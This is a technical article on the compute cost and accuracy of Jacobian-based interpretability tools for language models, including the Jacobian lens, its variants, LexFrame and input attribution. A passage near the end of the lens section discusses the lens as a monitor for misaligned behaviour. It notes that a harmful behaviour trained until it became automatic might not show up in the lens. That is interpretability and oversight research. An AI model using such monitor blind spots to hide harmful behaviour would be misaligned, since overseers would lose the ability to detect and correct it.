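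In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) read out what a model associates with an entity, such as a country or a person, by multiplying the entity's internal state by Jacobians taken at about eight reference entities of the same type. Each product took the same number of passes whatever the model's width, whereas building each matrix would have taken one pass per unit of width. Reproducing all their results on seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, takes about 35 GPU-hours.

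The construction needs extra memory that is easy to overlook. The second differentiation goes through the operations of the first backward pass, so each of those operations needs a derivative. Fused attention kernels have a hand-written backward pass that lacks one, so Rohweder and colleagues switched to ordinary attention in 32-bit precision, which stores the full table of attention weights. Their main prompt, a name followed by "is known for", was only a few tokens long, so the tables were tiny. On Llama 3.1 70B at 10,000 tokens, the same switch would require storing the 2,560 GB of attention tables that fused kernels avoid.

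Another way to get a product is to run the model twice, with the input moved slightly in the direction u and then in the opposite direction, and divide the difference in outputs by the distance between the two inputs. *JaRS* (2026), a method for finding memorised regions in the output of image generators, does this without any backward pass. It needs the sum of each row of a Jacobian, and a single product gives all of these sums. In the two-by-two example, multiplying by (1, 1) gives the row sums 7 and 4. This approach works with any attention kernel, but it has the rounding problems of all finite differences.

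### One block at a time

A full Jacobian can also be computed one layer at a time. Each layer adds something to the residual stream, so the Jacobian across one layer is the identity matrix plus the derivative of what the layer adds. Computing it takes d passes through that layer alone, with only that layer's activations in memory. Doing this for all L layers takes the same 24Ld³ operations per token as before, so the method saves memory but not arithmetic. It also gives a separate matrix for each layer, and multiplying these matrices together takes another 2d³ operations per multiplication, which adds about a twelfth to the total.

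For some components, a formula gives the Jacobian faster than repeated passes. Jaca and colleagues write the Jacobian of a Llama-style MLP in terms of its three weight matrices and the values of its gate. The software rescales the rows of two of the matrices, adds the rescaled matrices and multiplies the sum by the third. For a model of width d with Llama's proportions, this takes 7d³ operations per token, which is a third of what d passes through the MLP would take but still cubic in the width.

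In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact layer Jacobians for the open-weight models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They took the internal state at the last token of each of 1,000 text samples and passed it through an isolated copy of every layer. For Llama, this produced 32,000 matrices of size 4,096 × 4,096. By the operation count, computing them takes about as much compute as running the model on 3.6 million tokens, which a research group can manage.

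The calculation needs little compute and memory because each isolated layer received a single token, so attention operated only on that token. The matrices are exact for this case but omit any influence between positions. In a real prompt, a change at one token can affect another at layer 10 and, through it, later tokens at layer 20. Multiplying one-token matrices misses all such routes. Including them requires the full-sequence Jacobian, which has (Td)² entries.

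When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied Llama's layers together, the product had an effective rank of about 7 out of a possible 4,096. Effective rank measures how many independent directions account for most of a matrix's squared size. It was 5.9 for Gemma and about 42 for OLMo. Before training, OLMo's was about 326, so training seems to cause most of the reduction. If Jacobians in real contexts have similarly low effective rank, a few products with well-chosen vectors could recover much of their overall effect. But a direction that contributes little to the squared size could still matter for a rare behaviour that a researcher wants to detect.

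### Estimates from random vectors

A researcher can estimate a Jacobian J from random vectors, without choosing directions in advance. Each vector v has d entries drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the matrix vvᵀ equals the identity matrix on average. A backward pass that uses v as its output weights returns the row vᵀJ. Multiplying v by this row gives vvᵀJ, which equals J on average. The estimate is the mean of vvᵀJ over m random vectors.

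The error follows in a few steps. Write M for the average of the m matrices vvᵀ, so that the estimate is MJ and its error is (M − I)J. For a Gaussian vector, the average of (vvᵀ)² is (d + 2)I. Subtracting the square of the mean, which is I, leaves (d + 1)I. Averaging m independent vectors divides this by m. The expected squared size of the error is therefore (d + 1)/m times the squared size of J, where squared size means the sum of all squared entries. The typical relative error is

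√((d + 1)/m).

For Llama's width of 8,192, this gives the following figures.

| Backward passes | Typical relative error |
|---|---|
| 82 | 1,000% |
| 819 | 316% |
| 8,192 | 100% |
| 819,300 | 10% |

Guessing that every entry is zero gives an error of 100%. The random estimate does no better with 8,192 passes, while building the matrix row by row takes the same number of passes and has no error. Gaussian vectors are inefficient because they overlap. Random orthogonal vectors avoid this and give the exact matrix after d passes, but their error after m passes is √(d/m − 1), which is still 100% after d/2 passes.

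Each pass returns 8,192 numbers, and the matrix has 67 million. So unless the matrix has structure to exploit, no choice of vectors can recover it from many fewer than d passes. Averages over many prompts are different because errors on different prompts partly cancel.

Random vectors work much better for estimating a single number, such as the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace equals the average of vᵀJv over random vectors v, and each vector takes one pass. For a Jacobian close to the identity matrix, the relative error with m vectors at width d is about √(2/(dm)), or 1.6% at Llama's width with one vector. This error shrinks as models get wider. It is larger when positive and negative diagonal entries nearly cancel, since the trace is then small compared with the matrix. *Flow Perturbation++* (2026), a paper on sampling in physics, reports that an exact D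 × D Jacobian takes 1 + D passes, while a trace estimate with N random vectors takes 1 + N.

Training can also use noisy estimates. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) compares how two groups of inputs affect a generator's output. It uses K random vectors per sample instead of about d backward passes, with K much smaller than d, and never stores the full Jacobians.

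Finding the few directions that a Jacobian stretches most is also feasible. Jaca and colleagues did this for attention over a whole sequence, where the full matrix was too big to store. They multiplied a random direction by the Jacobian and then by its transpose, rescaled the result, and repeated the process 50 times. Each round amplifies the most-stretched direction relative to the others, so these 100 products were enough to estimate the largest stretching factor. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this factor was above 1 at every layer, which means that attention can amplify small changes.

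The number of products increases mainly with the number of directions the researcher keeps, so the saving over d passes grows with the model's width. *FishBack* (2026), a method for steering a model by editing its internal state, keeps 50 directions of a matrix derived from the Jacobian, which takes 140 products, equivalent to about 280 partial forward passes. The method then reuses the result for 30 steering steps, because recomputing it at each step took about 30 times as much compute and was less accurate.

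### The detached Jacobian

An ordinary Jacobian predicts the effect of small changes to the input, but multiplying it by the input doesn't generally reproduce the output. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) describes a modified matrix, the detached Jacobian, that does reproduce the output. The method writes each operation in the model as A(x) multiplied by x, where A(x) depends on the input. It then holds A(x) at its value from the forward pass and differentiates only the remaining x.

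The activation function Swish multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 2 this number is 0.881, so the output is 1.76. The ordinary derivative is 1.09, and 1.09 × 2 = 2.18, which is higher than the actual output. Freezing the multiplier, which means treating it as a constant, makes the derivative 0.881, and 0.881 × 2 gives the correct 1.76. But the frozen derivative underestimates the effect of small changes here. Raising x by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.0109, while the frozen derivative gives 0.0088.

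Golden freezes three kinds of term:

- in normalisation, the number that the vector is divided by;
- in the MLP, the gate, leaving the other factor free;
- in attention, the weights that say how much each token takes from the others, leaving the values free.

The result is one d × d matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's starting vector by its matrix and adding up the products gives the model's final vector. This works only if the model's linear layers add no constant terms, as in many open-weight models.

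The reconstruction is exact apart from rounding. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports a relative error of about one in a million with 32-bit numbers and one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers. Its models included Llama 3.3 70B with weights compressed to 4 bits. The later version reports an error below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers and covers models up to Qwen 3 14B.

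An exact reconstruction doesn't show that the matrices assign credit correctly. For the product xy at x = 2 and y = 5, freezing either factor reproduces the output of 10 exactly but credits all of it to the other factor. Freezing the attention weights similarly leaves the matrices with no information about why the model attended to one token rather than another. The matrices still contain recognisable content. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that their strongest directions corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit".

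Freezing terms doesn't reduce the number of passes, which is still d. Golden reports about 10 seconds for an 8-token prompt on Llama 3.2 3B (width 3,072), using a GPU with 24 GB of memory. That is about 15 trillion operations per second. At the same speed, a 1,000-token prompt on Llama 3.1 70B would take roughly 20 hours. Golden also reports 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B in 64-bit precision on a 40 GB GPU, but 14 billion 64-bit weights take up 112 GB, so some of the model was probably stored elsewhere or at lower precision.

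To handle longer prompts, Golden used repeated products to find only the strongest directions. On Gemma 3 4B, this gave the top 16 directions for prompts of up to 100 tokens. An 80 GB GPU could handle a little over 400 tokens when computing only the strongest direction for each token. These prompts are short by current standards, even though the method leaves out most of the matrix.

The matrices also apply to only one input, because different text produces different gates, attention weights and normalisation factors. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian changes greatly even a short distance from the original input. Each generated token extends the input, so explaining the next token takes a new set of matrices and another d backward passes.

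## The Jacobian lens, its cost and its accuracy

With the Jacobian lens, researchers pay for a large batch of full Jacobians once and reuse the result on every later prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper in which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method, defines one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

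Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The average runs over all such pairs of positions and over many prompts. To read an internal state h, a researcher computes

softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The top words are the ones that the state, on average across contexts, disposes the model to say now or later. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. The word "orange" came first in the lens at a range of layers, although the model never wrote it.

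### Fitting the matrices

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix runs each prompt forward once, then runs one backward pass for each of the d numbers in the final stream. Each backward pass starts with a weight of 1 on its number at every token position. For each earlier-layer state, it returns the sum of that state's effects on the number at the same position and all later ones. If increasing a state by one unit raises the number by 0.9 at its own position, 0.3 at the next and 0.1 at the one after, the pass returns 1.3. Averaging a layer's sums over token positions gives one row of J_ℓ, and the same pass gives that row for every layer.

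Starting from every position at once saves a great deal of compute. To keep the target positions separate on a 128-token prompt, Llama 3.1 70B would need 128 × 8,192 backward passes, or about a million. The lens needs only their sum, so 8,192 are enough. (Summing instead of averaging makes the matrix larger by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes.)

By default, Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, the backward passes then take

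1,000 × 128 × 8,192 × 140 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the fit takes about 100 GPU-hours. Meta trained the model on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which took about 40,000 times as much compute. The developer of a frontier model can easily run such a fit, even though the compute required grows with depth times the cube of width.

The software usually runs several backward passes together by copying the prompt and starting each copy's backward pass from a different number. This keeps the GPU busy but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, and each copy needs its own activations. For 128 tokens on Llama, these take about 1.7 GB per copy, so 64 copies would need 107 GB on top of the weights.

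### Using fewer passes

Gurnee and colleagues also varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000. On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens beat both older lenses they compared it with using only 10 prompts, and more prompts improved it only modestly. Ten prompts would take about one GPU-hour on Llama. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, calls this amount of work "doable even on frontier models" and reports a replication of the paper's core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

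So few prompts are enough partly because each one contributes over a hundred positions to the average. *Anthropic's J-Lens* measured the sampling error on GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, and found that it shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. Matrices averaged over 10 prompts therefore have ten times the error of those averaged over 1,000. The error at layer 4 was about four times that at layer 20, so by the same rule layer 4 would need 16 times as many prompts to be equally accurate.

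Finding lens directions for only a few words avoids most of the backward passes. The direction for one word is that word's row of the unembedding matrix multiplied by J_ℓ, which is an averaged vector-Jacobian product. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation for Apple computers, computes it with one backward pass per batch of text instead of d. On Llama, directions for 100 words over 1,000 prompts would take about 1.2 GPU-hours instead of 100.

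Random vectors help less. *jspace-lenses*, a set of lenses on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes one for Llama 3.1 8B computed with 32 random projections per prompt instead of 4,096 exact rows. Its 1,000 prompts took 32,000 passes, about as many as exact rows would take for eight prompts. If the software draws new Gaussian vectors for each prompt, the error formula from the previous section gives a relative error of at least √(4,097/32,000), or 36%. Exact rows on eight prompts have a smaller expected squared error for about the same number of passes, because random vectors add error even when every prompt has the same Jacobian.

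### Measured fitting times

Published times are longer than the operation count suggests. The table compares three fits on 128-token prompts with the estimate for Llama.

| Model | Width | Hardware | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | One L4 GPU | 22 seconds |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 2,048 | Apple M4 laptop | About 9 minutes |
| Inkling | 6,144 | Eight H200 GPUs | About 526 seconds |
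| Llama 3.1 70B, estimated | 8,192 | Eight GPUs at 400 trillion operations per second each | 46 seconds |

The GPT-2 figure comes from *Anthropic's J-Lens*, which puts the full 1,000-prompt fit at about 6.7 hours. The GPU ran at 12% of its peak speed. At the same percentage of peak, a fit for Llama on H100 GPUs would take about 340 GPU-hours instead of 100.

The DeepSeek fit, from another Hugging Face collection, *jspace-lenses*, covered 40 prompts and ran overnight. The largest fit, *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, used 250 prompts on a large open model. It took 18.6 hours on two eight-GPU servers, or nearly 300 GPU-hours. Per prompt, that is more than 11 times the Llama estimate for a narrower model. The software had to expand four-bit weights as it ran, which probably explains part of the gap.

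*JLence* reports that computing the lens on a laptop-class chip took about 90 seconds for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 13 minutes for a 7-billion one and 20 minutes for a 9-billion one, using much less text than the standard recipe. The largest model's weights took up 34 GB in 32-bit precision, and the software also keeps the forward pass's activations in memory until the last backward pass finishes. If the text was too long, the program used too much memory and the operating system stopped it.

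### The cost of a reading

According to Gurnee and colleagues, a reading requires little compute because it takes "a single matrix multiplication per layer". This is accurate for the step that multiplies a state by J_ℓ. On Llama, that step takes 2d² (134 million) operations per layer, and doing it at all 80 layers takes about 8% of the compute of a forward pass.

But the result is a vector of 8,192 numbers, and turning it into a ranked list of words takes another multiplication, this time by the unembedding matrix. That takes 2dV operations, or 2.1 billion, at each layer, whereas the model itself does this multiplication only once per token.

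| Reading for one token of Llama 3.1 70B | Operations | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen words at 80 layers | 0.13 billion | 0.001 |
| Full vocabulary at one layer | 2.2 billion | 0.016 |
| Full vocabulary at 25 layers | 56 billion | 0.4 |
| Full vocabulary at 80 layers | 179 billion | 1.3 |

Gurnee and colleagues generally report 25 evenly spaced layers, which corresponds to the third row. By the 12Ld² rule, reading every layer takes as much compute as 1/12 + V/(12d) forward passes. This amount doesn't depend on depth, and it falls as models get wider unless their vocabularies grow too. A model twice as wide as Llama with the same vocabulary would need about 0.7 forward passes.

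The software multiplies the chosen words' unembedding rows by J_ℓ in advance. Each score is then a single dot product with the internal state, so scoring 100 words takes only a thousandth of the compute of a forward pass. But these scores leave out the normalisation, which needs the whole vector J_ℓ h, so a score of 5 at one token may not mean the same as a score of 5 at another. *Anthropic's J-Lens* also warns against applying softmax to a short list, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and some word on the list will always get a high one, even if the conversation is unrelated to all of them. On GPT-2 medium, scoring 100 words at five layers added 0.17% to the arithmetic but about 1.2% to the running time, because launching each small operation also takes time.

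Reading takes far more compute when the goal is to list the concepts active in a state without near-duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues do this by approximating the state as a sum of up to about 25 lens directions, chosen step by step. A straightforward implementation compares what remains of the state with all 128,256 directions at each step. For Llama, that takes about 53 billion operations at a single layer, more than a third of a forward pass.

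Storing the 80 matrices takes 10.7 GB at two bytes per number, compared with 140 GB for the model's weights. Storing the directions for every word instead would take 168 GB, while storing them for 100 words would take 131 MB. Compressing the matrices may not save space. *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that keeping 90% of a matrix's variance on GPT-2 medium took between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 dimensions. A compressed matrix is stored as two factors, which together take more space than the original if more than 512 dimensions are kept.

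### Recovering unspoken concepts

Reading the older lenses takes about as much compute as reading the Jacobian lens. The logit lens (2020) applies the normalisation and unembedding directly to an intermediate state, which is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. It needs no fitting and saves about 6% of the compute for a full-vocabulary reading on Llama. It works best in late layers, where states already resemble the final stream.

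Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They trained a matrix and a constant vector for each layer so that the readings match the model's final output. They found it more predictive and reliable than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to infer a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how often this concept was among each lens's top k words at any layer, for a range of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and word associations, and larger for multilingual text, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens did worst overall and recovered almost none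 of the concepts in the association and poetry sets.

The lenses gave different results on a question that required the model to identify Mars and answer "red". The top word in the Jacobian lens was "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave word fragments in the first 58% of the model's depth but found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onward. Its training rewards guessing the final answer early, which pushes the intermediate step down its ranking of words.

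A hit at any layer counts towards the score, and irrelevant words don't lower it. The score therefore gives little information about how often the lens would mislead an auditor who doesn't already know which concept to look for.

Changing the internal states is a stronger test. On the questions with several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped pairs of concepts by measuring how much of a state lay along each word's lens direction and exchanging the two amounts, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. In an example from the explanatory article *J-Space* (2026), the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

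Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the answer more often than swaps along the other two lenses' directions in all three models tested, but they are still unreliable. *J-Space* reports one set of 192 trials that reused swaps such as France for China across questions about capitals, languages and continents. The swaps succeeded in 76 trials (40%) at normal strength and 101 (53%) at double strength.

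### Agreement with the model's output

The ranking reverses when the test is agreement with the model's next-token probabilities. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues trained for this, agrees best at every depth. The Jacobian lens does worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, because they want to find the information the model is using before its answer is determined.

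Some evidence suggests that agreement is a poor measure of what a state contains. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant vector, which is the same for every input and so cannot carry information about a particular state.

*Anthropic's J-Lens* tested next-token predictions on GPT-2 medium and found the logit lens more accurate than the Jacobian lens. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_ℓ raised the Jacobian lens's score at layer 12 to 0.294, above the logit lens's 0.275. In *JLence*, the two lenses performed about equally well in the middle of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At layer 19 of a 7-billion-parameter model, the Jacobian lens matched the model's top token 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. These replications suggest that the Jacobian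 lens works better on larger models, but they don't measure how well it recovers unspoken concepts.

### What averaging removes

An average can differ from every matrix that went into it. Suppose a state's effect on the word "yes" is +1 per unit in one context and −1 in another, perhaps because the second prompt includes an instruction to answer everything in reverse. The average effect is zero, even though the state affects the word in both contexts.

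Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive. The size of the averaged effect of a direction is the product of

- the average size of its effect in individual cases;
- its consistency across distances between tokens, from 0 to 1;
- its consistency across contexts, also from 0 to 1.

A document's topic would score well on the second factor because it stays the same over many tokens, while a word's part of speech changes too quickly. Information that the model uses in only one kind of context can disappear from the average, even if it strongly affects the output there.

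The average also contains noise. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a small proportion of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians in Qwen3-8B. When they kept only the top 20% of pairs, the average number of places per prompt where an intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words rose from 18.7 with the unfiltered lens to 22.1. With only the top 1%, it fell to 16.5. Filtering by pair also loses the compute saved by starting at every position at once. A direct implementation would need a separate set of passes for each target position, up to 128 times as many.

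Yan and colleagues also show that the averaged Jacobian would equal the best linear prediction of the final stream if internal states followed a normal distribution. Ostrow and colleagues point out that real states don't, because a few of their values are far larger than the rest. Even the best linear prediction misses curvature, and Yan and colleagues measured larger errors at layers further from the output, which is one explanation for the poor readings in early layers.

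### A limit on any fixed direction

In *Lexical Reference Frames* (October 2026), Gu, Zhang and colleagues measured how much context matters. For a given state and word, they used the full model and the actual preceding text to compute the gradient of the word's logit, relative to the average logit, at the same token position. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the state raises the word's logit fastest. They then asked how closely any direction fixed across contexts could match it.

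No fixed direction can have an average cosine above √κ with the gradients from many contexts, where κ is the average cosine between pairs of those gradients. If b is the average of the gradients after each is scaled to length 1, then the average cosine between a fixed unit vector r and the gradients is the dot product of r and b, which cannot exceed the length of b. For many contexts, the square of that length equals κ, so the length is √κ.

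At mid-depth, this limit was a cosine of 0.30 for SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 (an angle of about 70 degrees) for OLMo3-7B, two open models. After layer 16 of OLMo's 32 layers, the Jacobian lens was 77 degrees from the model's own directions, and the logit lens was 75 degrees from them. Both are much closer than chance, since random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost exactly at right angles.

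Gu and colleagues propose LexFrame, which reads a state by running it through the model's remaining layers while limiting how much it can draw on other tokens. At order 0, the method replaces the attention in those layers with a typical output that a linear formula predicts from the state. At order 1, the state attends to the preceding tokens as usual, but those tokens go through the later layers by the order-0 method and so don't attend to one another. Each higher order allows one more round of attention between tokens. With no limit, the method reproduces the model's output exactly at every layer.

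| Averages for SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B | Jacobian lens | LexFrame, order 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the model's output, in nats | 7.51 and 6.19 | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Agreement with the model's top token | 14% and 13% | 86% and 86% |
| Correlation with the effect of replacing a state | 0.28 and 0.24 | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Predictions changed by moving a state along the direction | 78% and 79% | 92% and 94% |

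At mid-depth, the order-1 directions had an average cosine of 0.97 with the model's own directions in both models. The third row of the table reports a real intervention. Gu and colleagues replaced the state at one position with a state from another, completed the forward pass and measured the change in output. Differences between Jacobian lens readings predicted this change poorly.

### The cost of reading through the remaining layers

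LexFrame needs no backward passes. Its only preparation is one forward pass over a sample of text and a linear regression for each layer. Readings, on the other hand, take much more compute than with a lens. At order n, the software runs n + 1 versions of the sequence through the layers above the state. Starting from every layer in turn covers (L + 1)/2 full forward passes on average per version, so the total is

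(n + 1)(L + 1)/2 forward passes.

For Llama at order 1, that is 81 forward passes to read a sequence at all layers together, or one to read it at layer 40 alone. Once its matrices are fitted, the Jacobian lens takes 1.3 forward passes for all layers and 0.016 for layer 40.

Fitting the lens on P prompts takes about Pd backward passes, so Gu and colleagues calculate that it uses less total compute than LexFrame only after about Pd/(L + 1) sequences. For Llama this is about 101,000 sequences with the default 1,000 prompts, or 1,011 with 10 prompts. A team examining a few hundred transcripts from a new training checkpoint would use less compute with LexFrame, while a service that reads millions of conversations would use far less with a lens.

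The measured times support the count. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 100 prompts took 18 times as long as preparing LexFrame and reading 64 test sequences at orders 0 to 2 for SmolLM3, and 44 times as long for OLMo3. The formulas give ratios of about 28 and 62.

### Different measures of success

Gu and colleagues judge a reading mainly by how well it matches what the model will do next in the given context. Gurnee and colleagues deliberately average over contexts to separate a general disposition to say a word from its use in one prompt. The direction limit therefore measures agreement with context-specific behavior, which the Jacobian lens is designed to average out. The comparison also uses only the effect on the current token's output, whereas the lens includes effects on later tokens. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, those later tokens account for most of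 the Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests.

LexFrame has difficulty with unspoken concepts because, at order 1, its reading settles on the model's final answer and keeps it over the last 81–82% of layers on average. A researcher can learn little about the unspoken concept "Mars" from a reading that is "red" throughout most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues make the same complaint about the tuned lens. Gu and colleagues didn't run the six tests of intermediate concepts, and they left out the tuned lens because its training target is the quantity they score. Their models are also small by current standards.

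This limit matters when a researcher wants to know which words a state makes more likely in one particular conversation, or to change the answer there with few side effects, because a fixed direction is a poor approximation at mid-depth. The lens can still work for generating ideas about what a model might be considering, and the tests on intermediate concepts are the more relevant evidence for that use.

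### Improved lenses with the same reading cost

*R-lens* introduces a version of the Jacobian lens that computes gradients differently, which makes readings in early layers clearer. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses, lists the changes. The software treats the normalisation factor and part of each MLP's activation function as constants, much as the detached Jacobian does. Where the MLP multiplies two vectors, the software halves the gradient to each. In the earlier example of xy at x = 2 and y = 5, this lowers each score from 10 to 5, so the two add up to the correct 10.

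These changes don't affect the forward pass and add little computation to the backward pass. The result is still one d × d matrix per layer, so fitting and reading the lens take about as much compute as before.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It also aims to reduce the noise in the average. The method sorts the internal states at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and combines these into one matrix using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readings. It also uses the R-lens's gradient rules and filters out spurious words. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it revealed intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier version, although they present the work as preliminary.

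Clustering shouldn't need more backward passes, because each pass already returns a separate gradient for every source position. But it needs memory for one set of matrices per cluster while the fit runs, and each set would take 10.7 GB for Llama. Reading takes the same amount of compute as with the original lens. The direction limit still applies, because the final matrix is the same for every context.

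### What a reading can establish

The lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it handles multi-token concepts badly. In a transcript about blackmail, it gave only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a template lens, which derives a direction for a whole word from passages that lead up to it. Each word takes a few hundred forward passes, so their list of about 12,700 words takes several million. The template lens recovered "blackmail", but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

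A reading is also only a list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any sign of how the model relates them. Some readings make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause is noise, a concept without a one-token name or something they failed to recognise. Readings in roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise.

They also make the broader claim that the lens identifies a special part of the model's internal state, which supports deliberate reasoning but not routine processing. This part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in internal states. *JLence* reproduced several of the paper's other results, but not this part's special role in reasoning. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing 40 lens-based directions cut performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for 40 random directions. *JLence* used a simpler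 method and much smaller models than the original paper, so the claim may still hold for frontier models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to flag transcripts for human review, but they don't consider it sufficient for detecting misaligned behaviour. In their experiments, models did well-practised tasks without using the part of the state that the lens reads. If training reinforced a harmful behaviour until it became equally automatic, the lens might show nothing unusual.

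## Attributing an output to input tokens

The Jacobian lens lists the words that an internal state makes a model more likely to output, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt led to them. Input attribution scores each prompt token by its contribution to a chosen output. When the output is one token, this takes a single gradient rather than a full Jacobian. Long answers are harder to attribute because each generated token is a separate output.

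### Four methods and the passes they need

Saliency takes the gradient of the target, usually a logit or a log probability, with respect to each token's embedding and uses the gradient's length as the token's score. Input-times-gradient multiplies each of the embedding's d numbers by its derivative and adds up the products, so a token that lowers the target gets a negative score. Both methods score all the prompt tokens with one forward pass and one activation-only backward pass.

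These methods use only the slope at the actual input. In the earlier example of xy at x = 2 and y = 5, input-times-gradient credits each input with 10, although the whole output is 10. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along a path from a baseline x′, such as all-zero embeddings, to the actual input x:

score of x_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i at the points x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m

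Here F is the target and m is the number of steps. Between (0, 0) and (2, 5), the derivative with respect to x rises steadily from 0 to 5 and averages 2.5, so x gets 2 × 2.5 = 5. The same calculation gives y a score of 5, and the two scores add up to the output of 10. With enough steps, the scores always add up to the difference between F at the input and F at the baseline. With 20 steps, this formula gives 5.25 for each input, which is 5% too high.

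Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so m steps take m times as much compute as saliency. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) used 20 steps in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*. They also used SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over several noisy copies of the input. They used five copies with five steps each, which required 25 pairs of passes.

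Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the target's value and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, from the last layer to the first. In a linear layer, each input receives a share proportional to its contribution. If z = 3a + b with a = 2 and b = 4, then z is 10, and a relevance of 10 splits into 6 for a and 4 for b.

Implementing this literally adds operations at every layer. *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, a documentation page for the relevance-propagation library LXT, explains how to avoid them. The software tracks relevance divided by value, which I'll write as g, rather than relevance itself.

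In the example, g is 10/10 = 1 at z. The chain rule multiplies g by the weights 3 and 1, and multiplying the results by the inputs 2 and 4 gives back 6 and 4. An ordinary backward pass therefore already does the right calculation for linear layers.

Only the nonlinear steps need a modified backward rule. Relevance passes through an activation function unchanged, so g has to be multiplied by the function's output divided by its input, instead of by its derivative. For Swish, this ratio is the multiplier that the detached Jacobian holds constant. Attention and normalisation need similar changes. With these rules in place, the programmer runs one backward pass and multiplies the result by the input.

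Timings support the claim that relevance propagation needs one backward pass. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a plain input gradient on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Relevance propagation took 2.3 to 2.8 seconds per ten output tokens, slightly less than the 2.5 to 3.1 seconds for the gradient.

### Measured times and fidelity

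In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using one 48 GB GPU. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, so the output to be explained was very short.

The table also includes results from a deletion test, averaged over three classification datasets. Huang and Chan removed tokens in order of their scores, 5% at a time, and measured how often the model's answer flipped. A higher test score means the method found tokens that mattered more.

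| Method | Passes | Seconds, Llama | Seconds, Mistral | Deletion, Llama | Deletion, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | None | – | – | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| Attention weights | 1 forward | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.276 | 0.302 |
| Saliency | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.246 | 0.259 |
| Input-times-gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| Integrated gradients | 16 forward, 16 backward | 6.45 | 9.05 | 0.245 | 0.252 |
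| ReAGent | Many forward | 17.5 | 18.7 | 0.237 | 0.233 |
| Value Zeroing | Many forward | 45.2 | 47.8 | 0.286 | 0.283 |

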